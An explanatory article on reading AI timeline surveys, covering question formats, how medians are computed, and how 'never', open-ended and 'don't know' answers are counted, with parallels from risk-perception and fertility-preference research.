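# How to read surveys of AI timelines when many people answer "never", "more than fifty years" or "nobody can know"

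## What do AI timeline surveys ask, and which answers are not dates?

In an AI timeline survey, researchers or pollsters ask people to estimate when a stated event in the development of artificial intelligence will happen. This event is the survey's *milestone*. It varies by survey and may be the arrival of a machine that does every job as well as a person, one that beats the best human experts at almost all mental work, or one that has feelings.

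AI timeline surveys predate the current excitement about AI. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a paper on expert opinion, describes an early poll in which the computer scientist Donald Michie asked sixty-seven British and American colleagues how many years remained until "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". Pollsters now ask the general public similar questions.

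Most readers see the result of an AI timeline survey as one number, often a median year, but the respondents usually include people who gave no year. Some said the milestone will never come, some chose a last option such as "more than fifty years", and some said they did not know or that nobody could know. How these answers are counted can change the result a lot, so it helps to look first at the options respondents were given.

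### Three ways to ask

The simplest format is a list of periods. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 US adults from the autumn of that year, is a typical example. Its question was "When do you think the following will be developed?" Respondents could answer that it already exists, pick one of four periods ranging from 1–2 years to 11–20 years, or choose "more than 20 years", "never" or "not sure". They did this for two milestones, "Expert-level AI" and "Superhuman AI". The first meant autonomous systems that "perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks", and the second meant systems that go significantly beyond the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. The description of Superhuman AI was hardly neutral, because it also told respondents that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within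 months or even weeks.

Some researchers split the question in two. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, report a 2024 survey of 1,026 Swedish adults, who first said whether AI development will or will not lead to computers or robots that can do all types of jobs as well as humans. Only those who answered "will" then chose a period, from less than 1 year to more than 20 years. The researchers later labelled everyone who chose "will not" as "never", which was not itself an answer option. This group makes up 71.6% of the people in their table. The label is a reasonable interpretation, but the question gave no time frame beyond "the future", so some respondents may have been thinking only of the next few decades.

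In the second format, respondents supply the number themselves. The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS), a repeated US study by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, asks people to guess how many years it will be until robots or AIs become sentient, or roughly, able to have feelings (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*). Asking for a guess encourages people with no settled view to write down a number.

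A 2023 supplement to AIMS included open questions of the same kind about artificial general intelligence (AGI, the usual name for AI with the full range of human mental abilities), human-level AI and superintelligence. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, explain that they deliberately left all three terms undefined to capture people's own understanding of them. As a result, two respondents who both write "5" may be predicting different events.

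In the third format, which has two versions, respondents give probabilities. In a *fixed-year* question, the pollster names a year and the respondent says how likely the milestone is by then. The best-known public example is *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) on a survey of 2,000 Americans. Respondents gave the probability that within 10, 20 and 50 years machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each task. The median answers were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068.

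In a *fixed-probability* question, the pollster names the probability and the respondent supplies the year. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* quotes an older survey in which Sandberg and Bostrom asked experts for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, assuming no global catastrophe halts progress. The median year for the 50% chance was 2050.

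Fixed-year and fixed-probability questions differ in how respondents can express disbelief. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers that used both. The milestone was an AI system with subjective experience, meaning that it perceives and feels from its own point of view. Respondents given a fixed-year question could express strong doubt by entering a low percentage for 2100. Those given a fixed-probability question had to name the years by which they thought the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and could not choose "never".

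In a separate question, the researchers asked for the probability that such a system will never exist, and the public's median answer was 25%. A person who gives "never" a 25% chance leaves at most 75% for all future years combined, so by that person's own estimate the chance never reaches 90%. At least half of the public sample gave "never" a chance of 25% or more, yet the public's median year for 90% was 2075. Dreksler and colleagues warn that the missing option may have made these forecasts earlier and less reliable.

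### How answers become a median or a curve

The *median* is the date given by the middle respondent when the answers are ordered from earliest to latest. Researchers prefer it to the average because a few very remote dates can make the average much later. When Dreksler and colleagues asked the public for the year of a 50% chance, the median was 2050 and the average was 2179.

The median can also be found without knowing the exact dates of the latest answers, as long as they are known to fall after the middle one. But it requires putting every answer in order by date, and "not sure" can't be placed in that order.

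A *cumulative distribution* keeps more of the information. For each year, it gives the total that falls in or before that year. The total can be one person's probability, such as 20% by 2035 and 60% by 2060, or a share of respondents. The Swedish figures for AI that does all jobs, for example, give a curve of shares. Adding up the periods puts 4.8% of the sample within 5 years, 13.1% within 10 and 22.9% within 20. Another 5.4% chose "more than 20 years". The curve cannot rise above 28.3%, because everyone else said that it will not happen.

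### Answers that do not fit on a calendar

"More than 20 years" is an *open-ended category*, a last option with no upper limit. It counts as a *dated answer* because it places the milestone after a certain point. A Swede who expected robots to do every job by 2050 and one who expected it around 2900 ticked the same box. Statisticians call such an answer *censored*. The term is common in medical research, where a study may end while some patients are still alive, so the researchers know only the minimum time those patients lived. A good analysis of a survey still uses the lower limit that a censored answer gives.

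A *"never" answer* is a claim that there will be no date, so it sets no limit on one. It is a stronger claim than "more than 20 years" or "I doubt it", although a respondent with few options to choose from may use it to mean either.

*No-answer responses* include "don't know", "not sure", a skipped question, and the statement that the question cannot be answered. That last response is a claim about what anyone can know, not just about the respondent's own knowledge. Pollsters rarely let people draw that distinction. Bryson Gillette's poll, for example, offered "not sure" but no way to say that the question cannot be answered. The Swedish questionnaire offered neither option, so undecided respondents are harder to see. In the researchers' table, the row for AI that does all jobs covers 938 of the 1,026 respondents. The other 88 chose neither "will not" nor a period, and the row's percentages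 exclude them.

Some respondents say that the AI milestone they are asked about has already been reached. This answer places the date before today without saying how far back, so it is censored in the opposite direction from "more than fifty years". In one poll by Public First, a British research company, 28% of respondents believed that human-level AGI had already arrived. In the 2024 AIMS survey, 17% of the nationally representative sample thought that sentient AI already exists, and another 38% were not sure, which must make it hard for them to say how many years away it is.

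Someone who thinks of intelligence mainly as knowing and reasoning could reasonably answer that AI has already reached some milestones. When YouGov (2026) asked Americans in July to compare AI with humans, 44% said that AI is better at questions that require factual knowledge and 18% said that it is worse. On complex reasoning, 33% said that AI is better and 28% said that it is worse.

A survey question about the future of AI can collect almost no dates. A repeated US survey question, which Our World in Data reproduces, has five options: most robots have already developed higher intelligence than humans, robots will be able to do so in the future, they will never be able to, none of these, and don't know. Only people who choose "in the future" have a date in mind, and the question does not collect it.

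### Shares of people and probabilities

Reports on these surveys use two kinds of percentage that look the same in print. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the published summary of the Bryson Gillette poll, gives 49% for expert-level AI within 2 years. This is a *share of people*, since about half of the respondents chose the 1–2 year period or an earlier answer. GovAI's headline reports that the public predicts a 54% likelihood of high-level machine intelligence within 10 years. This is the *probability* that the median respondent gave, not the share of Americans who expected the milestone by 2028.

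The average probability that people give a milestone can differ widely from the share of people who think it more likely than not. Suppose everyone in a town thinks there is a 40% chance of the milestone by 2035. The average probability is 40%, but nobody thinks it more likely than not. Now suppose 40% of the town is certain it will come by 2035 and the rest are certain it will not. The average is still 40%, but people's opinions are completely different from those in the first case.

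It is hard to tell these towns apart very well from answers to a list of periods, because each person has to pick one period even if they think several are possible. One respondent may tick the most likely period, and another the period in which the cumulative probability passes 50%. Neither can add that they are only 30% sure.

### Belief and forecast

People read timeline surveys either to learn what Americans, Swedes or AI researchers believe, or to get a forecast of the event. Readers can easily shift from one purpose to the other.

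How well a survey describes a population's views depends on whether the sample resembles the population and whether people understood the question. The sample alone can change the results a lot. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis put the AIMS questions to two groups of US adults in the same two months of 2024, one recruited through panels to match the census and the other from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies. The groups differed significantly on 82% of the items. For example, 17% of the first group believed that sentient AI already exists, compared with 11% of the Prolific group.

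A more representative sample would describe people's views more accurately but do little to improve the forecast. If respondents have no way of knowing when the milestone will come, even a perfectly representative sample only shows what people guess. Fors Connolly and colleagues concede that it is unclear how informed the public's guesses are.

Specialists know far more about the technology, but they aren't proven forecasters of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, says that large expert surveys can show how opinion is distributed within the field, but that the experts necessarily have no track record of predicting AGI. Nobody can check whether the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

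Survey answers depend heavily on wording. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at all tasks by 2047, and a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automated by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so it is hard to see how both dates could be good forecasts, though both are valid records of how researchers answered each question.

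GovAI combined its American respondents' probabilities into a single curve, which reached 50% in 2026. The same method gave 2061 for AI researchers surveyed in 2016 about a stricter milestone. It is now 2026, but that doesn't make the Americans' figure right or wrong, because a 50% chance is compatible with the milestone either arriving on time or not.

How to treat people who give no date also depends on whether the survey is used to describe beliefs or to make a forecast. A description should report "nobody can know" with the other results, because it is a belief like any other. That answer gives a forecast no year to use, so the forecaster has to decide how to handle the people who chose it.

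### A poll of 100 invented people

Real surveys differ in many ways at once, so a small made-up one makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose a pollster asks 100 people when AI will be able to do every job as well as people can, and nobody thinks it already can. They answer as follows.

| Answer | People | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 22 | Dated |
| 11 to 25 years | 14 | Dated |
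| 26 to 50 years | 9 | Dated |
| More than 50 years | 8 | Dated, but open-ended and therefore censored |
| Never | 17 | "Never" answer |
| It cannot be answered | 30 | No-answer response |

A newspaper that wanted one figure from this poll would probably ask for the median, and the median depends on which of these people the pollster counts.

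## How many people give no date, and how far does the wording decide it?

In the invented poll, 47 of the 100 people gave no date: 17 said "never" and 30 said that the question cannot be answered. In real surveys about advanced AI, the share of people who rule the milestone out ranges from almost none to a large majority, and the share who say they don't know ranges from about zero to about 40%. Some of this variation reflects what people believe, but much of it comes from the questionnaire.

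### The recent polls

Pollsters now often ask the public about AI, but they rarely ask when it will reach a given level of ability. A typical example is the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers two US surveys from this year, each with about 1,300 adults. Its twenty questions are about people's use of AI, its effects, regulation and data centres, and none is about timelines.

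The main recent exception is Bryson Gillette's poll from autumn 2025. A few other polls ask something close to a timeline question. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 US adults in October 2025, and the technology news site Android Central reported their views on the claim that AI will never surpass human intelligence. In July 2026 YouGov asked whether AI can already think better than the average person.

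| Poll | Sample | Question | Answers offered | Share saying it won't happen | Don't know or not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, 29 Sept–5 Oct 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When will expert-level and superhuman AI be developed? | Already exists, five periods, never, not sure | "Very few" | Offered |
| Same poll | Same | How will each be developed? | Several ways of developing it, prevented, not sure | 15% for expert-level AI, 23% for superhuman AI | 10% and 11% |
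| Yahoo/YouGov, 23–27 Oct 2025 | 1,770 US adults | How likely is it that AI will improve but never surpass human intelligence? | Degrees of likelihood | 61% (very or somewhat likely) | – |
| YouGov, 16–20 July 2026 | 1,110 US adult citizens | Does AI currently think better or worse than the average person? | Better, about the same, worse | Not asked | 13% gave none of these answers |

This evidence is thin because all of the samples are American, only the first row covers a timeline question, and Bryson Gillette's written summary doesn't give the number of people who chose "never".

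### How many people say "never"?

The first two rows of the table come from the same respondents, yet the answers are somewhat inconsistent. Very few people said that expert-level or superhuman AI will never be developed. But when Bryson Gillette asked how development will go, 15% said that either the technology or the government will prevent expert-level AI, and 23% said the same of superhuman AI.

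Many of the people who chose "prevented" apparently didn't choose "never" on the timeline question, even though something prevented for good never happens. They may have had a temporary ban in mind. Or "never" may look extreme at the end of a list of periods, while "prevented" is easier to choose because it comes with a reason.

The Yahoo/YouGov result, from about three weeks later, may be compatible with the first row, though it seems to contradict it. Android Central reports that 61% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI will keep getting better but never overtake human intelligence. Someone who finds this somewhat likely may still think there's a fair chance that AI will surpass us, and could choose a time period if a pollster offered a list. The statement also includes a claim that hardly anyone disputes, that AI will keep improving.

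The milestone is different too. Bryson Gillette described what the AI would be able to do, while people asked about "human intelligence" had to decide what counts. Some of them probably include creativity. In YouGov's 2026 poll, 37% of Americans said AI is worse than people at questions that require creativity, and only 25% said it is better.

Asking about a fixed number of years can leave almost nobody answering "never". The GovAI survey asked Americans how likely high-level machine intelligence was within 50 years. The lowest available answer, and so the closest to "never", was a chance of less than 5%, and only 2.3% chose it. In the Swedish survey, which asked whether AI will or will not come to do all types of jobs, 71.6% said that it will not. This gap does not show that Swedes are thirty times as sceptical as Americans, because the question formats differ. The surveys also differ in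 country, year and milestone, so nobody can say how much of the gap is due to the format.

### How GovAI counted all 2,000 people

The GovAI survey also shows how "don't know" answers can disappear from published results. The main table in Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's 2019 report gives forecasts from 2,000 respondents, the whole sample. Yet 12% of the same people answered "I don't know" when asked whether they supported developing high-level machine intelligence, and 18% did so when asked whether its effects would be good or bad. It seems unlikely that all of these people could estimate the chance of it existing by 2028.

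The questionnaire in GovAI's *Appendix B* offered "I don't know" as an answer to the forecast question. For the 10-year forecast, 12.9% of respondents chose it, compared with 14.2% for the 20-year forecast and 15.5% for the 50-year forecast. These people still appear in the table because, according to GovAI's *Appendix A*, Zhang and Dafoe replaced every "don't know" and every missing answer with the average of the answers they had, unless they said otherwise.

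This rule seems to have produced the survey's best-known number, the median forecast of 54% by 2028. Respondents chose from seven probability ranges, and Zhang and Dafoe gave each range a single value, usually its midpoint. The answers for the 10-year forecast were as follows.

| Answer | Value | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 5% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| 5–20% | 12.5% | 8.2% |
| 20–40% | 30% | 14.8% |
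| 40–60% | 50% | 20.3% |
| 60–80% | 70% | 21.1% |
| 80–95% | 87.5% | 10.7% |
| More than 95% | 97.5% | 7.4% |
| I don't know, or skipped | None | 13.0% |

The rule assigns 54% to everyone who didn't answer, because that is the average answer of the 87% who did. No respondent can have given that answer, since 54% is not one of the seven values.

We find the median by putting the whole sample in order. The four lowest ranges contain 47.8% of the sample, and the people with the filled-in value of 54% come next, bringing the total to 60.8%. The middle of the sample falls among them, so the "median respondent" almost certainly said "I don't know". Zhang and Dafoe don't mention this, but it follows from their tables and their rule. If we leave out the people who gave no forecast, the median moves to the 40–60% range, which has a value of 50%.

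An error of four percentage points is not big, and the filled-in answers barely change the median in the 20-year and 50-year forecasts. But the median doesn't show that about one person in eight declined to give a forecast. AI Impacts, a research group that catalogues surveys on AI, quotes the figure as what "the median respondent predicts", so its readers have no reason to suspect that anyone declined.

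### "Not sure" about AI that already exists

The share of people who don't commit themselves can be much higher than GovAI's 13%. For the AIMS survey in spring 2023, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, 2024) asked 1,169 US adults whether any robots or AIs that currently exist are sentient. They defined sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences. Respondents could answer yes, no or not sure, and 39.0% were not sure.

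The paper gives the share who answered "no" as 24.2% in its text but 42% in its chart. The text probably has two digits swapped. With 18.8% for "yes" and 39.0% for "not sure", its figures add up to only 82%, but they would add up to exactly 100% if "no" were 42.2%. The chart is more trustworthy, and it makes "no" the most common answer, slightly ahead of "not sure".

Other rounds of the survey gave results similar to the 39%. Anthis and colleagues found no significant change in the answers between 2021 and 2023, although ChatGPT came out in between, and 38% were unsure in the 2024 round. The question is about the present, so the difficulty of predicting the future can't explain why these people are unsure. They may not know what current systems are like, or they may doubt that anyone can tell whether a machine feels something.

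### Does the subject matter, or only the options?

The GovAI questionnaire helps to separate the two because it offered "I don't know" on almost every question. Differences between those questions must therefore have a cause other than the presence of the option.

The share of people who say they don't know clearly depends on the subject. Zhang and Dafoe used the same seven ranges of probability for several predictions about the next 10 years, and 5.2% said they didn't know about major natural disasters, compared with 9.4% for harmful consequences of AI and 12.9% for high-level machine intelligence. People also seem more willing to give an opinion than to judge a matter of fact. Only 9.5% didn't know whether they supported the development of AI, but 23% couldn't rate American AI research against that of other industrialised countries, and 27% couldn't rate China's.

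The other answers on the list may also affect how many people say they don't know. The question on support for AI had a neutral middle answer, "neither support nor oppose", which 28% of people chose. Zhang and Dafoe offered no middle answer when they asked whether AI and automation will create more jobs than they eliminate, and between 24% and 26% said they didn't know. Some of them might have chosen a middle answer if there had been one. But the statement that AI requires careful management had no middle answer either, and only 11% said they didn't know, presumably because most people agreed with it.

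For the jobs question, Zhang and Dafoe randomly assigned respondents to a version that mentioned 10 years, 20 years, 50 years or no period. When asked about 10 years, 26% answered "don't know", compared with 24% when asked about 50, so a more distant future did not make people less willing to answer.

Expertise makes some difference to how often people say they don't know. In autumn 2023 the Imagining the Digital Future Center, a US research centre at Elon University, asked experts whether there will be scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI has been achieved, and 6% said they didn't know. In 2025 the centre compared experts with the public and found that the public was notably more often unsure on some questions. The 6% is probably too low, because only 231 of the 328 experts who answered at least one question in the 2023 survey answered the set on AGI, and the percentages leave out the other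 97. Those 97 may have been busy, or they may have thought that questions like these have no good answer.

### The same "I don't know" can end up in different rows

Pollsters also differ in how they count these people. Pew Research Center (2026), which surveyed 3,488 Americans about AI in June, changes the meaning of its "no answer" row from question to question. If a question offers "not sure" as an option, the row includes only people who skipped the question online or refused to answer it by telephone. Otherwise, the row also includes people who told a telephone interviewer that they didn't know.

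People answering an online survey can't tell an interviewer that they don't know. Without a "not sure" option, they can only skip the question, and people seldom do that. Only two or three of 2,000 respondents skipped each GovAI forecast question, though they could also choose "I don't know". An online poll without that option can therefore make it seem that nearly everyone has a view.

A missing "not sure" option may also explain a contrast in the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys. In February and March 2026, 33% of respondents were not sure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulating AI, but only 1% of the same sample were not sure whether the government has done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate it. Annenberg combines "don't know", "not sure" and refusals in a single column, and its tables don't show which questions offered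 "not sure" on the screen. The first question could just be harder, but 1% is very low when a third of the same sample was unsure about a related question.

### What happens when researchers change only the option

To measure how much the option matters, survey researchers use a *split ballot*. They randomly give half the sample one version of a question and the other half another version, so any large difference in the answers must come from the wording. Comparing different questions can't settle this, because the subject changes too.

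Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran many of these experiments in US surveys in the 1970s and collected them in their 1981 book *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*. In one, interviewers asked people whether they agreed that the Russian leaders were basically trying to get along with America. In the standard version, about 15% said they didn't know. In the second version, interviewers first said that not everyone has an opinion on this and asked people whether they had one, and about 38% said they didn't.

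Survey researchers call this kind of introduction a *filter*. In Schuman and Presser's experiments, a filter typically moved about a fifth of the sample from giving an opinion to giving none. Quinnipiac University (2026) uses a milder version in its AI polling, asking whether the people leading AI development represent your interests or not, "or don't you know enough about it to say?"

With an effect of that size, removing "it cannot be answered" from the list in the invented poll would lead 22 of the 30 people who chose it to pick another answer. The newspaper would then report that 8% of people declined to answer instead of 30%, although nobody had changed their mind about AI.

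In the Russian example, the filter changed the balance of opinion much less than the number of opinions. Of the people who took a side, about 59% agreed when there was no filter and about 63% when there was one. Schuman and Presser found this quite often, which is reassuring for anyone who only wants to know which side is ahead. It is less reassuring for timelines, because a median date stays the same only if the people who drop out would have given much the same dates as those who stay. We can't learn whether they would from an experiment that used a question about Russian leaders.

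### Invented opinions or avoided effort?

Survey researchers disagree about whether a no-opinion option improves the results. The case in favour is that people without an opinion will otherwise make one up. George Bishop and colleagues demonstrated this in *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980) by asking people in the Cincinnati area whether the Public Affairs Act of 1975 should be repealed. There was no such act, but about a third of the people who were asked directly took a position on it. Among people who were first asked whether they had an opinion, only a small minority took a position.

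These answers aren't necessarily random. In later work on real but obscure bills, Schuman and Presser concluded that many people make an educated guess about the subject from the question's wording and respond to that. Something similar could easily happen when a pollster asks when "artificial general intelligence" will arrive but doesn't define the term. A person who has never heard it can work out that it means something like very clever computers, and give a date for those.

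Jon Krosnick and colleagues made the fullest case against offering a no-opinion option in their 2002 paper, *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*. They argued that many people do have opinions but have to do some work to put them into words, and that a no-opinion option lets them avoid that work. This is called *satisficing*, which means settling for an answer that is good enough instead of looking for the best one.

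Krosnick and colleagues used nine experiments from three household surveys to test whether offering a "no opinion" option removes made-up answers. If it does, answers collected without the option should be of lower quality. For example, people should contradict themselves more when asked again later. The researchers found no such loss of quality. People chose the option more often when they had less education, when the question came late in the survey, when they could answer privately instead of aloud, and when they put little effort into the survey.

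The finding on education does little to settle the dispute. People with less education may be avoiding effort, but they may also have fewer opinions on the subjects pollsters ask about. Two recent AI polls have the same ambiguity, because either side would have predicted their results. In Annenberg's survey from early 2026, 23% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month were not sure about its impact on the country over the next 10 years, compared with 5% of heavy users. Bryson Gillette gave respondents a quiz on what AI can already do, and 14% of the low scorers were not sure how expert-level AI will be developed, compared with 7% of the high scorers.

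The position of a question in the survey is better evidence for Krosnick's view. People don't know less about a subject because the question comes late, so if they choose "no opinion" more often on late questions, some of them must be doing so because they are tired rather than because they don't know enough to answer.

It is less clear how far this applies to AI timelines. Krosnick and colleagues studied attitudes, and most people can work out whether they are for or against something with a moment's thought. A date for human-level AI is a prediction, and more thought may not help a respondent reach one. In that respect, timeline questions seem more like Bishop's, although guessing about the future is not a mistake in the way that giving an opinion on a non-existent law is.

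People are willing to guess. When Verasight's *2026 Predictions* asked 2,000 US adults who would win the football World Cup, 68% named a team and 32% said they didn't know. The most common choice was the United States, with 16%. These are real answers to a question that invited a guess, but they don't show knowledge of the result.

For a timeline survey, both sides of the dispute are probably right about some of the respondents. A poll without the option collects dates from people who had none in mind, while adding it leads some people who could have given a rough date to choose it because it is easier. A split ballot on the timeline question could measure the combined effect. It wouldn't show why people chose the option, because someone who can't be bothered to think about the date ticks the same box as someone who has thought about it for years and decided that nobody can know.

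## What do people mean by "nobody can know"?

The 30 people in the invented poll who said the question cannot be answered may have meant at least five different things. A follow-up question would often show which one each person meant.

| What the person means | Follow-up that would reveal it | What it implies for an estimate |
|---|---|---|
| I have no view | "Had you thought about this before today?" | Nothing about the date |
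| I have a view, but it is very uncertain | "What are the earliest and latest years that seem realistic to you?" | A wide range of dates, which an analyst can use |
| The milestone is too vague | The same question with a precise definition | A date for the defined milestone, but not for the original one |
| Nobody can predict such events | "Could an expert who studied this for a year give a useful estimate?" | No date, but a reason to trust other people's dates less |
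| I don't want to make the effort | An easier question, such as "before or after 2050?" | Probably a rough date that the original question was too demanding to collect |

A person can mean more than one of these. People with no view and people who don't want to make the effort are the hardest to tell apart, because both may answer the easier question by picking at random. Asking them again a few weeks later helps, since people who picked at random will often change their answer.

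Most people who say "don't know" are not claiming that nobody can know. In Verasight's *Many Americans don't know how long people in their area live* (2024), 28% of 1,000 respondents said they didn't know how long people typically live in their area. Statisticians publish life expectancy figures, so these respondents were describing a gap in their own knowledge.

### When "no idea" looks like a number

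Some people who have no idea still give a number. In the 1990s, researchers noticed that far too many people answered exactly 50% in surveys on unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. In *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) found in two studies that this "blip" appeared when people had to come up with a percentage themselves but vanished when they could choose from a scale that showed the possible answers. Apparently, some people wrote "50" because they were thinking of "fifty-fifty", which they used to mean that they had no idea.

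Asking people what they meant gives more direct evidence. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, had 1,020 people estimate their chance of living or dying in the next 10 years and then say whether this was a good estimate or they didn't know. People who answered 50% were more likely to say they didn't know. Whatever number they gave, the estimates of people who said they didn't know were less closely related to their age, illnesses and visits to specialists, as we would expect if the numbers meant less.

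The same researchers used a follow-up question that distinguishes personal ignorance from the belief that nobody can know. In *Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (2018), Bruine de Bruin and Carman describe its four options. Two are for respondents who consider their number a relatively good estimate, and the others are "I actually have no idea about the chances" and "No one can know the chances". A timeline survey could use almost the same words.

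Their 2018 study also tested whether a different answer format reduces the problem. They randomly assigned 5,366 Dutch adults to type a percentage, click on a line running from 0% to 100%, or click on a similar line that magnified the area they clicked. Among people who typed a percentage, 32% of answers were 0%, 50% or 100%. With the plain line, this share fell to 15% after rounding to whole numbers. Answers of 50% fell by only about 4 percentage points, so some of the blip remained.

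The line may also make uncertain people harder to identify. Bruine de Bruin and Carman cite earlier research suggesting that people who would have typed "50" to mean "no idea" click more or less anywhere on a line. This didn't make the data worse overall, since answers given on the line matched people's health and behaviour at least as well as typed answers did. But a reader who would notice too many 50s can't tell a random click at 37% from an estimate. Some people may also choose the middle of a scale. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, a UK study, suggests that for many people an average risk "feels like" 50%, or the middle of a slider.

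These round answers are common in the US Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans. Hudomiet and Willis (2012) report in *Estimating Second Order Probability Beliefs from Subjective Survival Data* that only 5% of respondents refused to answer its probability questions in 1998, but 52% of the answers were 0% or 100% and another 15% were 50%. Some of these answers may have been sincere, since the questions covered various subjects. But in later rounds, interviewers asked people who gave themselves a 50% chance of reaching a certain age what they meant, and about two-thirds said they were "just unsure". A low refusal rate is therefore poor evidence that people have a view.

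Hudomiet and Willis propose an explanation that also covers answers of 0% and 100%. They assume that people have in mind many possible values for their chance of survival, *p*, and that a curve *g(p)* describes how plausible each value seems to them. A person reports the *mode*, the value where the curve is highest, or 50% if the belief is so spread out that no value stands out.

An answer of 0% can then come from someone who is far from certain. Suppose a person's curve is highest at 0% and falls in a straight line to zero at 100%. They would answer 0%, the mode, but the average of all the values, weighted by plausibility, is 33%. Someone who gives human-level AI a 0% chance by 2050 could be just as uncertain.

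To test their model, Hudomiet and Willis compared survival forecasts from 2002 with who was still alive in 2010. Their model estimated low probabilities more accurately than a model in which people report the average of their curve, and it reproduced the excess of 0%, 50% and 100% answers. These results are encouraging, although a model can fit the answers without describing how people arrive at them.

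These answers can badly distort an average when the event is unlikely. Suppose 80 people give a milestone a 5% chance by 2030 and another 20 write "50" because they have no idea. The average is 14%, nearly three times the estimate of the people who had a view.

But deleting every 50% would be a mistake. Some people do think an event is as likely as not, and other numbers can be just as uninformative. *What can we learn from the fifties?*, a study of these answers, finds that 50s make up at most 70% of the uninformative answers it identifies. Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari asked people what range of probabilities they meant by their answer. According to Hudomiet and Willis, about half said their answer was exact, and the others gave ranges averaging 18 percentage points wide. People who answered 50% didn't give clearly wider ranges than people who gave other round numbers.

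For AI timelines, these findings matter most when respondents type in a percentage. GovAI's respondents had less reason to answer fifty-fifty when they were unsure, because they could say "I don't know", but nobody asked those who chose 40–60% what they meant.

### "Up to God"

Demographers have studied a similar problem for decades. Some women, when asked how many children they want, say that they don't know or that it is up to God. Demographers call these answers *non-numeric responses*, and their frequency varies widely between countries. *Unrealized fertility among women in low and middle-income countries* reports that 29% of women aged 44 to 48 in Chad gave such an answer about their ideal number of children, compared with less than 1% in India and South Africa.

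There are several theories about what these women mean. In 1973 the demographer Ansley Coale argued that birth rates fall only when having children enters "the calculus of conscious choice". On this view, a woman who says "up to God" has no preferred number because she doesn't think of family size as something to choose. Others suspected that she wants a very large family. A third theory is that she has thought about it but finds her future too uncertain to settle on a number. The theories lead to different predictions about who will give these answers.

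If the answers concealed a wish for many children, they should come mostly from women who resemble those who say they want large families. In 1985, Eric Jensen tested this with data from Guatemala and North India and found no such pattern. The answers seemed randomly spread among women with all kinds of preferences.

Coale's theory predicts that non-numeric answers will become rarer as women gain more control over how many children they have. *The demography of words* (Frye and Bachan, 2017) used 19 years of data from 32 countries and found that these answers declined most in the early stages of a country's move from large to small families. Education and knowledge of contraception were the most consistent predictors, and better-informed women were more likely to give a number. Riley, Hermalin and Rosero Bixby (1993) had already found a link between education and numeric answers in Costa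 Rica.

The uncertainty theory predicts more non-numeric answers where life is less predictable. *Uncertain future, non-numeric preferences, and the fertility transition* (Hayford and Agadjanian, 2011) tested this in rural Mozambique, where HIV was widespread and many men had left to find work. In 2006, interviewers asked married women aged 18 to 40 whether they wanted more children and, if so, how many. About 20% of those who wanted more gave no number. These women had a preference, since they had just said they wanted another child.

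Women who wanted more children were more likely to give no number if they lived in villages where many mothers had lost a child. The share was 24% in villages where more than 35% of mothers had lost a child, compared with 14% where fewer than 25% had. The relationship remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, religion and other factors. Women in homes without electricity, a sign of fewer resources to cope with a crisis, were also more likely to give no number (21% compared with 11%).

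Other results fit the theory less well. Hayford and Agadjanian expected women in unstable marriages to be less sure how many children they wanted, but those who knew or suspected that their husbands were unfaithful gave a number more often. Among women with at least five years of schooling, 12% gave no number, compared with 27% of women with no schooling, which Coale's theory would also predict. The study did not directly measure how uncertain each woman felt. It also counted "don't know" and "up to God" as the same answer, so it can't show whether women meant different things by them.

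The evidence supports both Coale's theory and the uncertainty theory to some extent, and both may be true of the same woman. Answers may also depend on how hard the interviewer presses for a number, which could explain why the share of non-numeric answers in Mozambique varied significantly between the twelve interviewers.

Someone who starts by saying that nobody can know may still give a number if the interviewer keeps listening. *Understanding fertility behavior of the Forcibly Displaced Myanmar Nationals in Bangladesh* reports interviews with 15 Rohingya refugees. Asked how many more children he intended to have, a father of seven said only that it was in the hand of Allah. A mother of nine began in the same way but added, "I think two more will be good enough." A questionnaire that recorded only the start of her answer would have put her in the same category as the father.

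People who give a number can also be unsure. In *Explaining uncertainty in women's fertility preferences*, a Dutch study, one in ten women didn't know how many children they wanted. Of those who gave a number, only a third felt strongly about it. In *The Flexibility of Fertility Preferences in a Context of Uncertainty*, researchers in Malawi measured this uncertainty by asking women how many children they wanted and then whether that number would change in each of 18 situations, such as a food shortage or the death of a parent. Researchers could likewise ask people in a timeline survey whether their date would change if, for example, governments restricted AI research.

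The comparison is limited because demographers ask women what they want, while timeline surveys ask people what will happen. Learning about contraception gives a woman some control over the size of her family, but learning about AI gives an ordinary person no control over when it reaches a milestone. The decline that Frye and Bachan found is therefore no reason to expect "nobody can know" answers to disappear as people learn more about AI.

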